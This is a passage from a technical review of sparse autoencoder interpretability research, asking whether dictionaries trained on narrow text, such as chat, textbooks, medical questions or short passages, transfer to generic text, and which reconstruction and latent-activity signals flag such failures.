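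Classical dictionary learning also fails as the number of features grows. Its MCC falls to about 0.3 at 10,000 features, on both familiar and withheld combinations. But the experiments on scale used only 5,000 training examples. With 10 active features per example, each of the 10,000 features appears five times on average, and roughly 70 never appear. The test of more training data used only 100 features, so a shortage of examples may explain some of the failure at larger sizes.

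The SAEs may also have been a weak baseline. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions activated about 90% of their latents, so they were hardly sparse. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty for per-sample inference over a wide range, but trained the SAEs with a penalty 1,000 times smaller than the one used for inference in the main comparison. These SAEs learned poor dictionaries, but a heavier penalty might have produced better ones.

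Real activations allowed only a test of whether each method's output helps to classify text. On Pythia-70M, classifiers scored 92.21% across eight datasets with either raw activations or SAE outputs, and 92.38% with classical dictionary learning, a difference about the size of the uncertainty. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, classical dictionary learning averaged 95.79%, the raw activations 95.62% and the TopK SAE 94.63%. Classical dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets. These results are not evidence about narrow training, because the Pythia dictionaries were trained on a sample of broad text and neither test withheld known combinations of features.

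### Feature hedging

Feature hedging, unlike the merged latent derived earlier, requires only correlated features and too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, attribute it to the reconstruction loss, since representing several features imperfectly can give a lower error than representing one perfectly.

Their simplest experiment has two features at right angles and an SAE with a single latent. When the features are independent, the latent learns the first one correctly, and the decoder bias includes the second at strength 0.2, equal to its frequency. When the second feature occurs only alongside the first, in 20% of cases, the latent mixes the two, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. Raising the L1 penalty doesn't help, because the mixture never makes the latent fire more often. If the second feature is less likely to occur when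 the first is present, the latent includes a negative amount of the second.

A short calculation shows how the mixture depends on the training text. Suppose the second feature accompanies the first with probability $p$ and never occurs alone. Ignoring the bias and the L1 penalty, the best single direction for a tied encoder and decoder is the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & p \\ p & p \end{pmatrix}.$$

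At $p = 0.2$, this direction contains 0.24 of the second feature for each unit of the first, close to the experimental result. At $p = 0.8$, it contains 0.88, and at $p = 1$ it contains equal amounts of both, as in the merged latent. If a prompt template pairs two features 80% of the time and web text pairs them 20% of the time, the latent learned from the template contains far too much of the second feature for web text.

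Adding latents can remove the problem in the toy model, where an SAE with one latent per feature learned both correlated features correctly. To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on broad text, added 64 latents, and continued training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. One new latent responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most along its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets.

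Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but every SAE hedged to some extent, even with 65,536. "Narrow" in this work refers to the number of latents, not the range of text. A task SAE usually has few latents, but its prompts also contain fewer features, so it might hedge less on its own prompts than an equally small SAE trained on web text. Generic text, however, contains correlations that the task SAE's latents never had to represent.

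### Correlated concepts in generated sentences

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, use a real language model but control its input sentences. A grammar generates 382,459 training sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. To correlate two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, they repeat sentences that contain both, varying the correlation from 0 to 1. The 1,007 test sentences have no built-in correlations. The experiment therefore changes how concepts co-occur between training and testing, but the test text is as narrow as the training text.

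Each concept's score is its correlation, on the test sentences, with the latent that correlates with it most strongly. SpADE, an SAE design that makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts, kept roughly the same score up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then declined. Sparse shift autoencoders, which train on the differences between the activations of two sentences, stayed stable up to a training correlation of 1. Ordinary SAEs trained on the generated sentences scored about as well as public SAEs trained on large collections of natural text. This comparison tests broadly trained SAEs on narrow text, the reverse of this report's question, and suggests that narrow training gave little advantage even on its own kind of text.

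Reconstruction worsened more. On Gemma-2-2B, the TopK SAE's explained variance fell from 78.1% with no correlation to 73.1% with complete correlation. The public SAE, trained on broad text, reached 93.6%, but it also differed in design and training length, so the comparison is rough.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the latents could control one concept at a time. They set the best latent for each concept to five times its highest training value and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on unrelated ones, so a score below 1 means the side effects are larger. TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M averaged 0.84 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.53 at 0.9. On Gemma-2-2B the scores rose from 0.45 to 0.67, so correlation alone in the training text doesn't explain the side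 effects.

### The distance from these tests to generic text

Real features may not behave like the ones in these experiments. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use random directions and a fixed number of active features, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their uncorrelated features and constant sparsity may miss the complexity of real data. SynthSAEBench adds correlations and hierarchies but still assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions, a view with known counterexamples. Mueller and colleagues use real activations, but they study only four concepts in simple sentences.

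The shift in the withheld-combination test is also mild. Every feature appears during training, so a good dictionary already contains all the directions it needs. An SAE trained on one prompt template would lack directions for many of the features on a web page, and per-sample inference can't add them. Researchers could test this case with SynthSAEBench by training an SAE with most of the 16,384 features switched off and then testing it with all of them available.

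## Autoencoders trained on one corpus and tested on another

Researchers can't switch a real language model's features on and off, but they can train two SAEs on different corpora and run each on the other's training text. The most informative such test used Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model.

### Chat against web text

One SAE was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various chatbots, and the other on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, much of it from the web. Both were standard ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, each trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings, using activations from the middle of the model.

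| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 | 96.18% |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 | 95.07% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 | 97.11% |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 | 93.66% |

The chat SAE was trained on the narrower corpus, so testing it on web text shows how narrower training carries over to generic text. It explained 6.7 percentage points less variance there than the web SAE did. In the reverse test, on chat, the web SAE explained 5.7 points less than the chat SAE. One training run per corpus is too few to interpret the difference between those two gaps.

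The loss increases are much less symmetric. On web text, the chat SAE raised the loss 2.2 times as much as the web SAE, while on chat, the web SAE raised it only 1.3 times as much as the chat SAE. When each SAE was used on its own kind of text, the two explained almost the same share of the variance, but the loss rose more on chat. So web text isn't simply more sensitive to reconstruction errors. Instead, the variance that the chat SAE missed on web text seems to have been unusually important for predicting the next token. A likely reason is that web text has a wider range of content than chat, but the test doesn't establish this.

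Part of the asymmetry may come from differences in L0, the average number of latents active per token. On chat, the web SAE's L0 was 75, about a third more than the chat SAE's 57. On web text, the chat SAE's was 71, about an eighth more than the web SAE's 63. Extra latents make reconstruction easier, so at equal L0 both gaps would probably be wider, and the gap on chat would probably widen more.

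Each SAE also activated more latents on text from the other's training corpus than on text from its own, as the earlier derivation for directions that never vary in training would predict.

Loss recovered makes this damage look small because it compares the loss increase with the increase from zero ablation. On web text, the loss increase more than doubles, but loss recovered falls only from 97.11% to 93.66%.

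The evidence comes from one layer of one small model, evaluated on 20 passages of 2,048 tokens each. The chat corpus is far from narrow, since people can ask a chatbot about anything. The experimenters also put both corpora into Qwen's chat format, wrapping each web passage as if it were a user's instruction. The formatting was therefore familiar to the chat SAE even on web text, and it might do worse on plain web pages. An SAE trained on one prompt template would face a much larger shift, and we can't infer from these results how badly it would do.

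### Missing concepts behind similar averages

The web SAE's explained variance on chat was only 5.7 points below the chat SAE's, but the web SAE represented the refusal direction much worse. This single direction in activation space strongly influences whether chat models refuse harmful requests.

To find this direction in Qwen, the experimenters used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged the activations at the last position of the harmful instructions and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and took the difference between the average reconstructions. The decoder's offset cancels out, which leaves

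$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $\bar{z}_i$ is its average strength. A latent contributes to the result only if it fires more strongly on one kind of instruction than on the other. The chat SAE's $\hat{r}$ was closer to the true refusal direction, both in angle and in squared error, although that SAE used fewer latents per token on chat.

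Another test measured how many latents each SAE needs to reconstruct the refusal direction. The experimenters ranked the latents by the size of their contribution, kept the top few, and used linear regression to find the coefficients that best reconstructed the direction. One latent from the chat SAE reconstructed it better than 32 latents from the web SAE.

The top latents in each SAE suggest why. In the chat SAE, the top latent fired mainly on the formatting tokens between a harmful request and the refusal. In the web SAE, the top latent also fired on formatting tokens, but often at the end of a reply, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. These descriptions are rough because they are based only on the examples that activated each latent most strongly.

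Explained variance can hide such a gap. If a feature appears in one token out of 500 and accounts for 10% of the variance at those tokens, an SAE that misses it completely loses about 0.02 percentage points of explained variance. The web SAE would have to miss nearly 300 such features to account for its 5.7-point deficit on chat.

The frequency rule from Templeton and colleagues may explain why the concept is missing. Harmful instructions to a chatbot are rare in web text, while passages that mention bombs or terrorism are more common. An SAE with about 32,000 latents may therefore learn a latent for harmful subjects in general but none for harmful requests.

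Two more comparisons suggest that the training text was responsible. An SAE trained on 100 million tokens of users' instructions alone also represented the refusal direction better than the web SAE, which was trained on 400 million tokens. So did an SAE trained on chat text using activations from Qwen's base model, even though the refusal direction came from the chat model. For this concept, the training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat model.

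These results all concern a broadly trained SAE tested on a narrower kind of text. The experimenters didn't test whether the chat SAE lacked concepts that are common on web pages but rare in chats. The frequency rule applies equally in both directions, so it predicts that the chat SAE would lack them.

### SAEs for a single domain

Most researchers who train SAEs for a domain want to describe that domain better, so they test them there. One comparison on Gemma 2B used collections of textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. It started from a broad SAE with 16 times as many latents as the activation has entries and tried three ways of adapting to a subject:

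- continuing to train the broad SAE on the textbooks
- training a small SAE from scratch on the textbooks alone, with only twice as many latents as entries
- freezing the broad SAE and training a residual SAE of the same small size on whatever the broad one failed to rebuild

Only the small SAE trained from scratch counts as narrow here. On the textbooks, it and the fine-tuned SAE each restored slightly more of the model's performance than the broad and residual SAEs combined. The small SAE had only an eighth as many latents as the fine-tuned one, as one would expect to suffice if textbooks on one subject contain far fewer features than the web.

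The comparison used generic text only to count how often each latent fired on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages. Latents in the small SAE typically fired more often there than latents in the residual SAE. That makes sense, because the small SAE must reconstruct the whole activation, including grammar and other content that textbooks share with web pages, while the broad SAE can reconstruct that content for the residual SAE. The higher firing rate is mildly encouraging for transfer, but a latent can fire often on web text and still fire in the wrong places. The comparison doesn't report reconstruction error or loss increase on web text.

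Two people also rated explanations of 100 random latents from each of the two small SAEs trained on college mathematics, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. The scale ran from 0 (unrelated to mathematics) to 2 (strongly related). The residual SAE's latents scored higher on average, and the results for biology were similar. One of the residual SAE's mathematics latents responded to associativity in the textbooks and never fired on the sample of web text. The best SAE for domain concepts may therefore work poorly on generic text if used alone, because it relies on the broad SAE for common features.

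The medical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* show a larger gain. They use the JumpReLU design on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, with widths from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents. The training set contains 195,000 clinical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0 and recovered more of the model's loss.

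Some of this gain may come from the format. About 94% of the examples come from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and the researchers converted every source to a uniform structure so that the SAE wouldn't have to learn many latents for the structure of the text. The Gemma Scope SAEs didn't have this advantage, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of medical content from the benefit of a fixed layout. The decoder bias can also absorb a fixed layout, which would cause errors on text with a different layout.

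*Resurrecting the Salmon* also fits a linear map that predicts an SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation. If the prediction is accurate, the SAE has probably left out features that it could in principle have represented. The medical SAEs had smaller errors than Gemma Scope, and those errors were harder to predict, which suggests that the medical SAEs had captured most of the linear structure in the medical text.

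The theory predicts the opposite result for a narrow SAE on generic text. Along a direction $w$ that kept a constant value $c$ in training, the error is $w \cdot x - c$, which a linear map predicts perfectly. The published comparisons cover only medical text, so they don't show whether the medical SAEs fail this way.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tests SAEs on datasets they weren't trained on, but the training and test datasets are all medical. It trains SAEs on vectors that represent whole texts and measures how well they help find relevant documents. With at most 256 active latents, the narrowest dictionaries matched or outperformed wider ones on every dataset. These retrieval results don't show how well the SAEs reconstruct unfamiliar text, and the training objective included a term for retrieval as well as reconstruction.

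### Choosing domain text from a broad corpus

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned a broad SAE on text about one subject. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to search OpenWebText for related passages, which gave them 13.9 million tokens. They fine-tuned a Gemma 2B SAE with 16,384 latents on these passages. The SAE had already been trained on OpenWebText, so the fine-tuning mostly changed how often it saw physics.

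The control was the same SAE trained further on all of OpenWebText, since extra training alone could improve an SAE. On physics papers, the SAEs fine-tuned on physics passages damaged the model's predictions less than the control did at the same L0. They also represented more of the rare words in those papers, many of them physics terms. The results for toxic text were similar.

Muhamed and colleagues' second physics test, which they call out-of-distribution, uses 700,000 tokens of physics instructions, which changes the format but keeps the subject. Results depended heavily on how the training passages were found. Searching by shared words worked reasonably well for the physics papers but badly for the instructions, and searching by similarity of meaning worked better on both. When they trained an SAE repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens, it improved on the papers but got worse on the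 instructions, probably because it had adapted to the papers' format. Training on too uniform a sample can therefore hurt transfer even within one subject, and a prompt template is more uniform than any of these samples.

The researchers also tested whether the specialised latents helped correct a biased classifier. The classifier predicted professions from biographies, but its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead. The researchers removed the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on all four combinations of gender and profession. The lowest of the four accuracies was 76.0% with the broad SAEs and 88.5% with the specialised ones. After they retrained the classifier, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so most of the advantage disappeared.

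The gain was larger for small dictionaries, which is consistent with the earlier argument about capacity. With only 4,096 of the original 32,768 latents, specialisation raised accuracy for the worst group from 48.6% to 78.8%. All of these accuracies are biased upward, because the researchers used labelled examples from all four groups to choose which latents to remove.

Another way to help rare concepts is to change the training objective. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average loss over $N$ examples with

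$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right).$$

The larger $t$ is, the more the result depends on the worst-reconstructed examples. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, their average is 2, but the formula gives about 3.7 for $t = 1$ and about 4.9 for $t = 10$. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, this objective lowered the highest errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. On physics papers, explanations of the resulting latents more accurately predicted where those latents would fire. Fine-tuning with the ordinary average loss had not improved the explanations, whereas the medical SAEs had clearer latents.

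The new objective only changes the weight of training examples, so it can't create a latent for something absent from the training text. Muhamed and colleagues report gains on physics, toxic text and biographies, but they don't report a test on general text, where fine-tuning may have made the SAEs worse.

### Text longer than the training passages

A training corpus can cover many subjects and still be narrow in passage length. One set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small was trained on OpenWebText, but only on passages of 128 tokens. In a later test on 1,024-token passages from the same corpus, the SAEs behaved normally up to position 128. Beyond that, L0, reconstruction error and the increase in loss all rose steeply. The SAEs for the early layers did worst, while the one for the last layer still worked well up to about 200 tokens.

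Activations were only slightly smaller at later positions, so their size doesn't explain the failure. In the first layer, the likely cause is that GPT-2 adds a different vector to the token's own vector at each position, and training an SAE on 128-token passages leaves out the vectors for later positions. Deeper in the model, activations are about ten times larger, so the position vectors make up only a small part of them. One of the researchers who ran the test therefore doubted that the position vectors explain the errors in those layers.

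He and colleagues tested a similar eightfold increase in length on Llama-3.1-8B and found only a mild decline. Llama models don't add position vectors to their activations, which may be part of the reason. The two experiments also differ in model size, SAE design and training length, so they don't isolate the cause.

The GPT-2 test also included two reading benchmarks. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 Small answered 26.6% of the sampled questions correctly. SAE reconstructions in the early layers barely reduced this score, but those in the late layers reduced it appreciably. In the Children's Book Test, the model fills in a missing word after reading 20 sentences. The unmodified model scored 41.9% on the sample. With reconstructions in some early layers, its accuracy fell to around zero, but with those in the later layers, it kept about two thirds of its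 accuracy. The longer passages in this benchmark probably explain why early-layer reconstructions failed there and not on LAMBADA.

Task SAEs have the same problem. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" has about 14 tokens. The training data for an SAE trained on such prompts includes no activations from later positions, so it doesn't cover most positions on a web page, whatever the page is about. A fair test on generic text would report results separately for each position, so that error from unfamiliar content can be distinguished from error due to length.

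### How many latents match across corpora

Comparing dictionaries directly can also show what the training text changes. If the language model determines the true feature directions, SAEs trained on different corpora should learn many of the same ones. But Nelson and colleagues found that even SAEs trained on identical text differ, so any such comparison needs a baseline.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a unique latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

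Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, and 42% on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000. Across nine Pythia SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a missing match doesn't show that a latent is meaningless.

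The baseline depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in TopK SAEs with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. So if two large SAEs trained on different corpora shared 30% of their latents, that alone would not be evidence that the corpora mattered.

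*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares TopK SAEs trained on different corpora and with different seeds, all with 12,288 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. It counts a latent as matched if its decoder direction is similar enough to any decoder direction in the other SAE. The corpora include TinyStories, which consists of simple children's stories written by a language model, and three broad corpora, OpenWebText, the Pile and RedPajama.

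| What differs between the two SAEs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.21% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11.48% |
| TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15.45% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.48% |
| Only the seed | about 55% |

Changing the corpus had a much larger effect than changing the seed. The three pairs that include TinyStories had the lowest scores, as one would expect if training on a narrow corpus gives an SAE different directions. Sparsity level and SAE design also mattered, but less than the corpus. SAEs that differed only in design matched on 43–60% of their latents.

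The relevant baseline for this table is its own 55% rather than the 30% from Llama, because the two figures come from different models, dictionary widths and matching rules. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* lets several latents match the same partner, which may inflate its scores, although Paulo and Belrose found that this choice made almost no difference in their data. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match, which makes their test stricter.

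A single percentage for each pair doesn't show whether the overlap is asymmetric. Most directions learned from TinyStories might also appear in the OpenWebText dictionary, while most directions learned from OpenWebText are missing from the TinyStories one. That would suggest that the narrow SAE's latents are also useful on web text but cover it poorly. The comparison would need to report what percentage of each dictionary's directions appear in the other.

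Match rates can also exaggerate the difference between two dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each latent is to have a close match under another seed. The latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little individual effect and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, however, they cover similar low-dimensional regions of activation space in every run, and each SAE divides those regions differently.

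Two SAEs with a low match rate might therefore reconstruct the same text about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs with different seeds, but SAEs trained on different corpora may also fail to match for another reason. An unmatched latent from the OpenWebText SAE may correspond to a region that the TinyStories SAE divides differently, in which case the TinyStories SAE can still reconstruct the text. But it may instead correspond to something that never occurs in children's stories, which the TinyStories SAE can't reconstruct.

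## Whether latents keep their meaning on unfamiliar text, and how failure shows

A latent can have a close match in another dictionary and still mean something different on new text. To test for this, researchers choose latents that track a property in one dataset and check whether they track it in others. The main tests on language models use SAEs trained on broad text, and use narrow data only to choose the latents. These tests show whether a meaning inferred from one kind of prompt holds on another, which also matters for narrowly trained SAEs, but they don't measure the effect of narrow training.

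### Latents for unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched for latents that show whether the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 has enough information to answer a question. They used the widest Gemma Scope SAEs available for that model, with about 131,000 latents. They chose latents on 2,000 examples, half of them answerable, from SQuAD, a dataset of passages followed by questions.

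For each latent, they recorded its value at the last token of the prompt and fitted a slope and an intercept to predict from this value whether the question was answerable. They then applied the best latents to four other datasets without refitting the slope or intercept. The results below are for layer 31, the later of the two layers they tested.

| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Latents chosen on SQuAD |
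|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage doesn't contain the answer | The best reached about 80% accuracy |
| Equation | One of the variables has no value | Several did well |
| IDK | The passage doesn't contain the answer | A few matched a probe on raw activations |
| Celebrity | The person is invented | A few did well |
| BoolQ | The passage belongs to a different yes/no question | Did badly |

How much a text looks like SQuAD is a poor guide to how well the latents transfer to it. They transferred badly to BoolQ, which also pairs passages with questions, but well to a list of equations, which has little in common with a SQuAD passage. Layer depth also mattered, and performance on the equations was much worse at layer 20.

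The SAEs did contain suitable latents for BoolQ, but the search on SQuAD had picked others. When Heindrich and colleagues chose latents separately for each dataset, the best single latent for each exceeded 80% accuracy. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it didn't beat the best single latent. The problem could be worse with an SAE trained only on SQuAD prompts, because its dictionary might not contain a suitable latent at all.

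Accuracy barely changed when the researchers tried five variations of the SQuAD template, such as "Text" and "Query" in place of "Passage" and "Question". This is mildly encouraging for latents chosen on a single template, although the SAE itself was trained on far more varied text.

Probes on raw activations had a similar problem. They reached about 90% on SQuAD but did badly on the celebrity questions. Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. So the unstable transfer comes partly from learning a general concept from one dataset, with or without an SAE.

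The main results also use each latent's value before the SAE sets small values to zero, so a latent could predict the answer without ever firing. With the values after this step, the search found fewer useful latents, but the overall pattern was the same.

### Changes of language and wording

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers for each of eight tasks, one on raw activations from Gemma 2 9B and one on selected latents from a broadly trained Gemma Scope SAE. They then tested both on text that differed from the training examples. They changed the language in three tasks, altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three others, and used more extreme versions of existing tests of grammar and logical entailment in the last two. The classifiers trained on raw activations generally did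 better on the changed text.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. One task was to recognise sentences that contain the phrase "living room". A latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. A latent labelled as responding to laboratory equipment scored slightly higher than the living room latent on the French sentences.

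By contrast, Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge latent that responded to the bridge in every language they tried. Latents therefore seem to vary in whether they work across languages, even among broadly trained SAEs. The living-room latent's label was accurate for the English sentences, which could not have shown that the label was too general.

The classifiers might also have failed because some of their latents matched the training text only by accident. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose three tasks where the SAE classifiers had transferred badly, asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, and removed the least relevant ones. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the changed text, by only 0.024 and 0.052. Accidental matches therefore explain little of the loss, and most of it seems to come from relevant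 latents that don't respond to the changed text.

Another task shows how a narrow dataset can suggest the wrong meaning for a latent. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Someone who saw only the score might have labelled it a latent for machine-written text.

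The researchers found the same flaw in their raw-activation classifier by running it on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile and looking at where it responded most strongly. This check needs no labelled examples, so it would be an easy first test for the latents of a narrow SAE.

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more favourable multilingual result in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary study that used latents to detect text about biological weapons. According to Heindrich and colleagues, the latents could generalise well to similar text in other languages, but only in specific settings. Performance could also drop when the text format differed between the training data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier. Heindrich and colleagues point out that the task depends mostly on vocabulary, which may make it easier than recognising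 whether a question has an answer.

Kantamneni and colleagues question another finding from this work, that classifiers built on latents slightly outperformed those built on raw activations. Bricken and colleagues used the highest value that each latent, and each entry of the raw activations, reached anywhere in the prompt. This made the raw-activation baseline weak, because single entries rarely have a clear meaning. Across 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using the latents' highest values beat a last-token baseline 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. This weakens the case for using latents in classifiers, but it doesn't contradict the multilingual result.

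### Reconstruction error and L0 as warning signs

Users seldom have labels for new text, but they can always compute reconstruction error and L0. Both measures rose when researchers swapped chat and web text between the two Qwen SAEs.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues studied these signs in a controlled setting in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026). They trained a small GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, which should contain almost no typos, and trained ReLU SAEs on the model's activations from the same stories. They avoided TopK SAEs because a TopK SAE's L0 can't change.

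The unfamiliar text contained a chosen share of words with one typo each. Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalisation. The model's tokens are single characters, so a typo couldn't change how the text was split.

The number of different latents that fired at least once in a passage rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word had a typo, the count was nearly 30% higher than on clean text. However, a more varied passage can raise this count without raising L0, the number of latents active per token.

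Suresh and colleagues combine error and latent activity in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training text, and $p_i$ is the fraction of its tokens on which latent $i$ fired. The second term gives more weight to rare latents. With natural logarithms, a latent adds about 6.9 per unit of strength if it fired on one training token in 1,000, about 2.2 if it fired on one in 10, and nothing if it fired on half of them.

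| Text given to the toy model | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| Clean stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

The poetry and Shakespeare results come the closest of these to testing a narrowly trained SAE on broader text, because the SAE was trained only on children's stories. But the language model was also trained only on children's stories, whereas the model behind a typical task SAE was trained on web text.

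The score detects large shifts much better than small ones. Its AUC for separating clean passages from misspelt ones was 0.999 when 80% of words had typos and 0.815 when 20% did. A threshold two standard deviations above the average score for clean text flagged 99.8% of the heavily misspelt passages and 2.3% of the clean ones, but the best threshold depends on the kind of text.

The Mahalanobis distance is a simpler measure that needs no SAE. It measures how far an activation lies from the average training activation, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. Its AUC was 0.982 with 80% typos and 0.762 with 20%, only slightly worse than the energy score.

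The researchers also retrained the SAE with three different seeds and got nearly identical results each time, as Gerasimov and colleagues' findings would suggest. The test doesn't show what the score would be with an untrained language model, because only the SAE's starting weights changed.

Adding the two signs into one score can hide a failure. The error term equals 1 on a token with the median training error, while the average score on clean stories is 527.9. If the researchers applied the formula as written, nearly all of the score comes from the latents. When a narrow SAE has no latents for some text, few might fire, and the score could stay normal or even fall while the error rose. A user should therefore check the error and L0 separately.

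Even then, both signs can miss a change of meaning. When the living-room latent fails to fire on a French sentence, L0 doesn't rise, and the missing feature adds error on only a few tokens. A latent that fires on a closely related concept may reduce the error, because its direction is partly right. A normal average is evidence that the SAE reconstructs the text about as well as usual, but each label still needs to be checked.

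### Looking at which latents fire

For TopK SAEs, the pattern of active latents can replace L0 as a warning sign. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers, not language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained TopK SAEs on several layers of two classifiers, using the ImageNet photographs the classifiers had been trained on. For each new image, they measured the cosine similarity between its latents and the average latents of the class the classifier predicted. Low similarity across layers marked the image as unfamiliar.

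On eight datasets with unfamiliar content, this method achieved an average AUC of 0.924 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. Its scores on individual datasets ranged from 0.726 on the hardest to 0.986 on handwritten digits. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, it had almost no advantage, at 0.896 against 0.893.

The researchers also tested whether the latents' labels still fitted new images. GPT-5.5 labelled each latent from the training images that activated it most strongly, then judged whether the labels of the most active latents described the new images. The labels fitted less often when the images had unfamiliar content or showed familiar content in an altered form. The gap was largest in the later layers.

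We should expect this kind of failure when labels from a narrow prompt set are applied to generic text, but the latents aren't necessarily the cause. If a classifier mistakes one object for another, a latent can correctly represent what the classifier detected even though its label doesn't describe the image.

An unusual pattern of active latents doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE works badly. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used Gemma 2 SAEs to detect requests outside an application's intended subject. They recorded which latents were most active on text within the subject and checked how many of those reappeared on new text. This gave an average AUC of 0.84, which rose to 0.92 when they recorded pairs of latents from neighbouring layers. The SAEs had been trained on broad text, so they may have represented the rejected requests well.

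The opposite mistake, taking new content for familiar content, is also possible. The method did poorly with the smaller Gemma model on CLINC150, a dataset of requests in 150 narrow categories. Shaheen and Mendelson think this happened because many different requests activated the same fairly general latents. A narrow dictionary makes fewer distinctions on most subjects, so it could have the same problem with new content.

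### Missing latents or an unusual state in the model

A high reconstruction error can mean that the SAE lacks latents for ordinary activations. It can also mean that the language model is in an unusual state, where its activations no longer break down into a few of its usual features. More latents would help in the first case, but in the second even a good SAE might reconstruct the activations poorly.

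The typo experiment can't separate these explanations, because the toy model and its SAE had both learned only from clean stories. Suresh and colleagues call the extra latents spurious, but they didn't train an SAE on the same model's activations from misspelt stories. If such an SAE had reconstructed those activations as well as the original SAE reconstructed clean ones, at the same L0, missing latents would have been the main cause.

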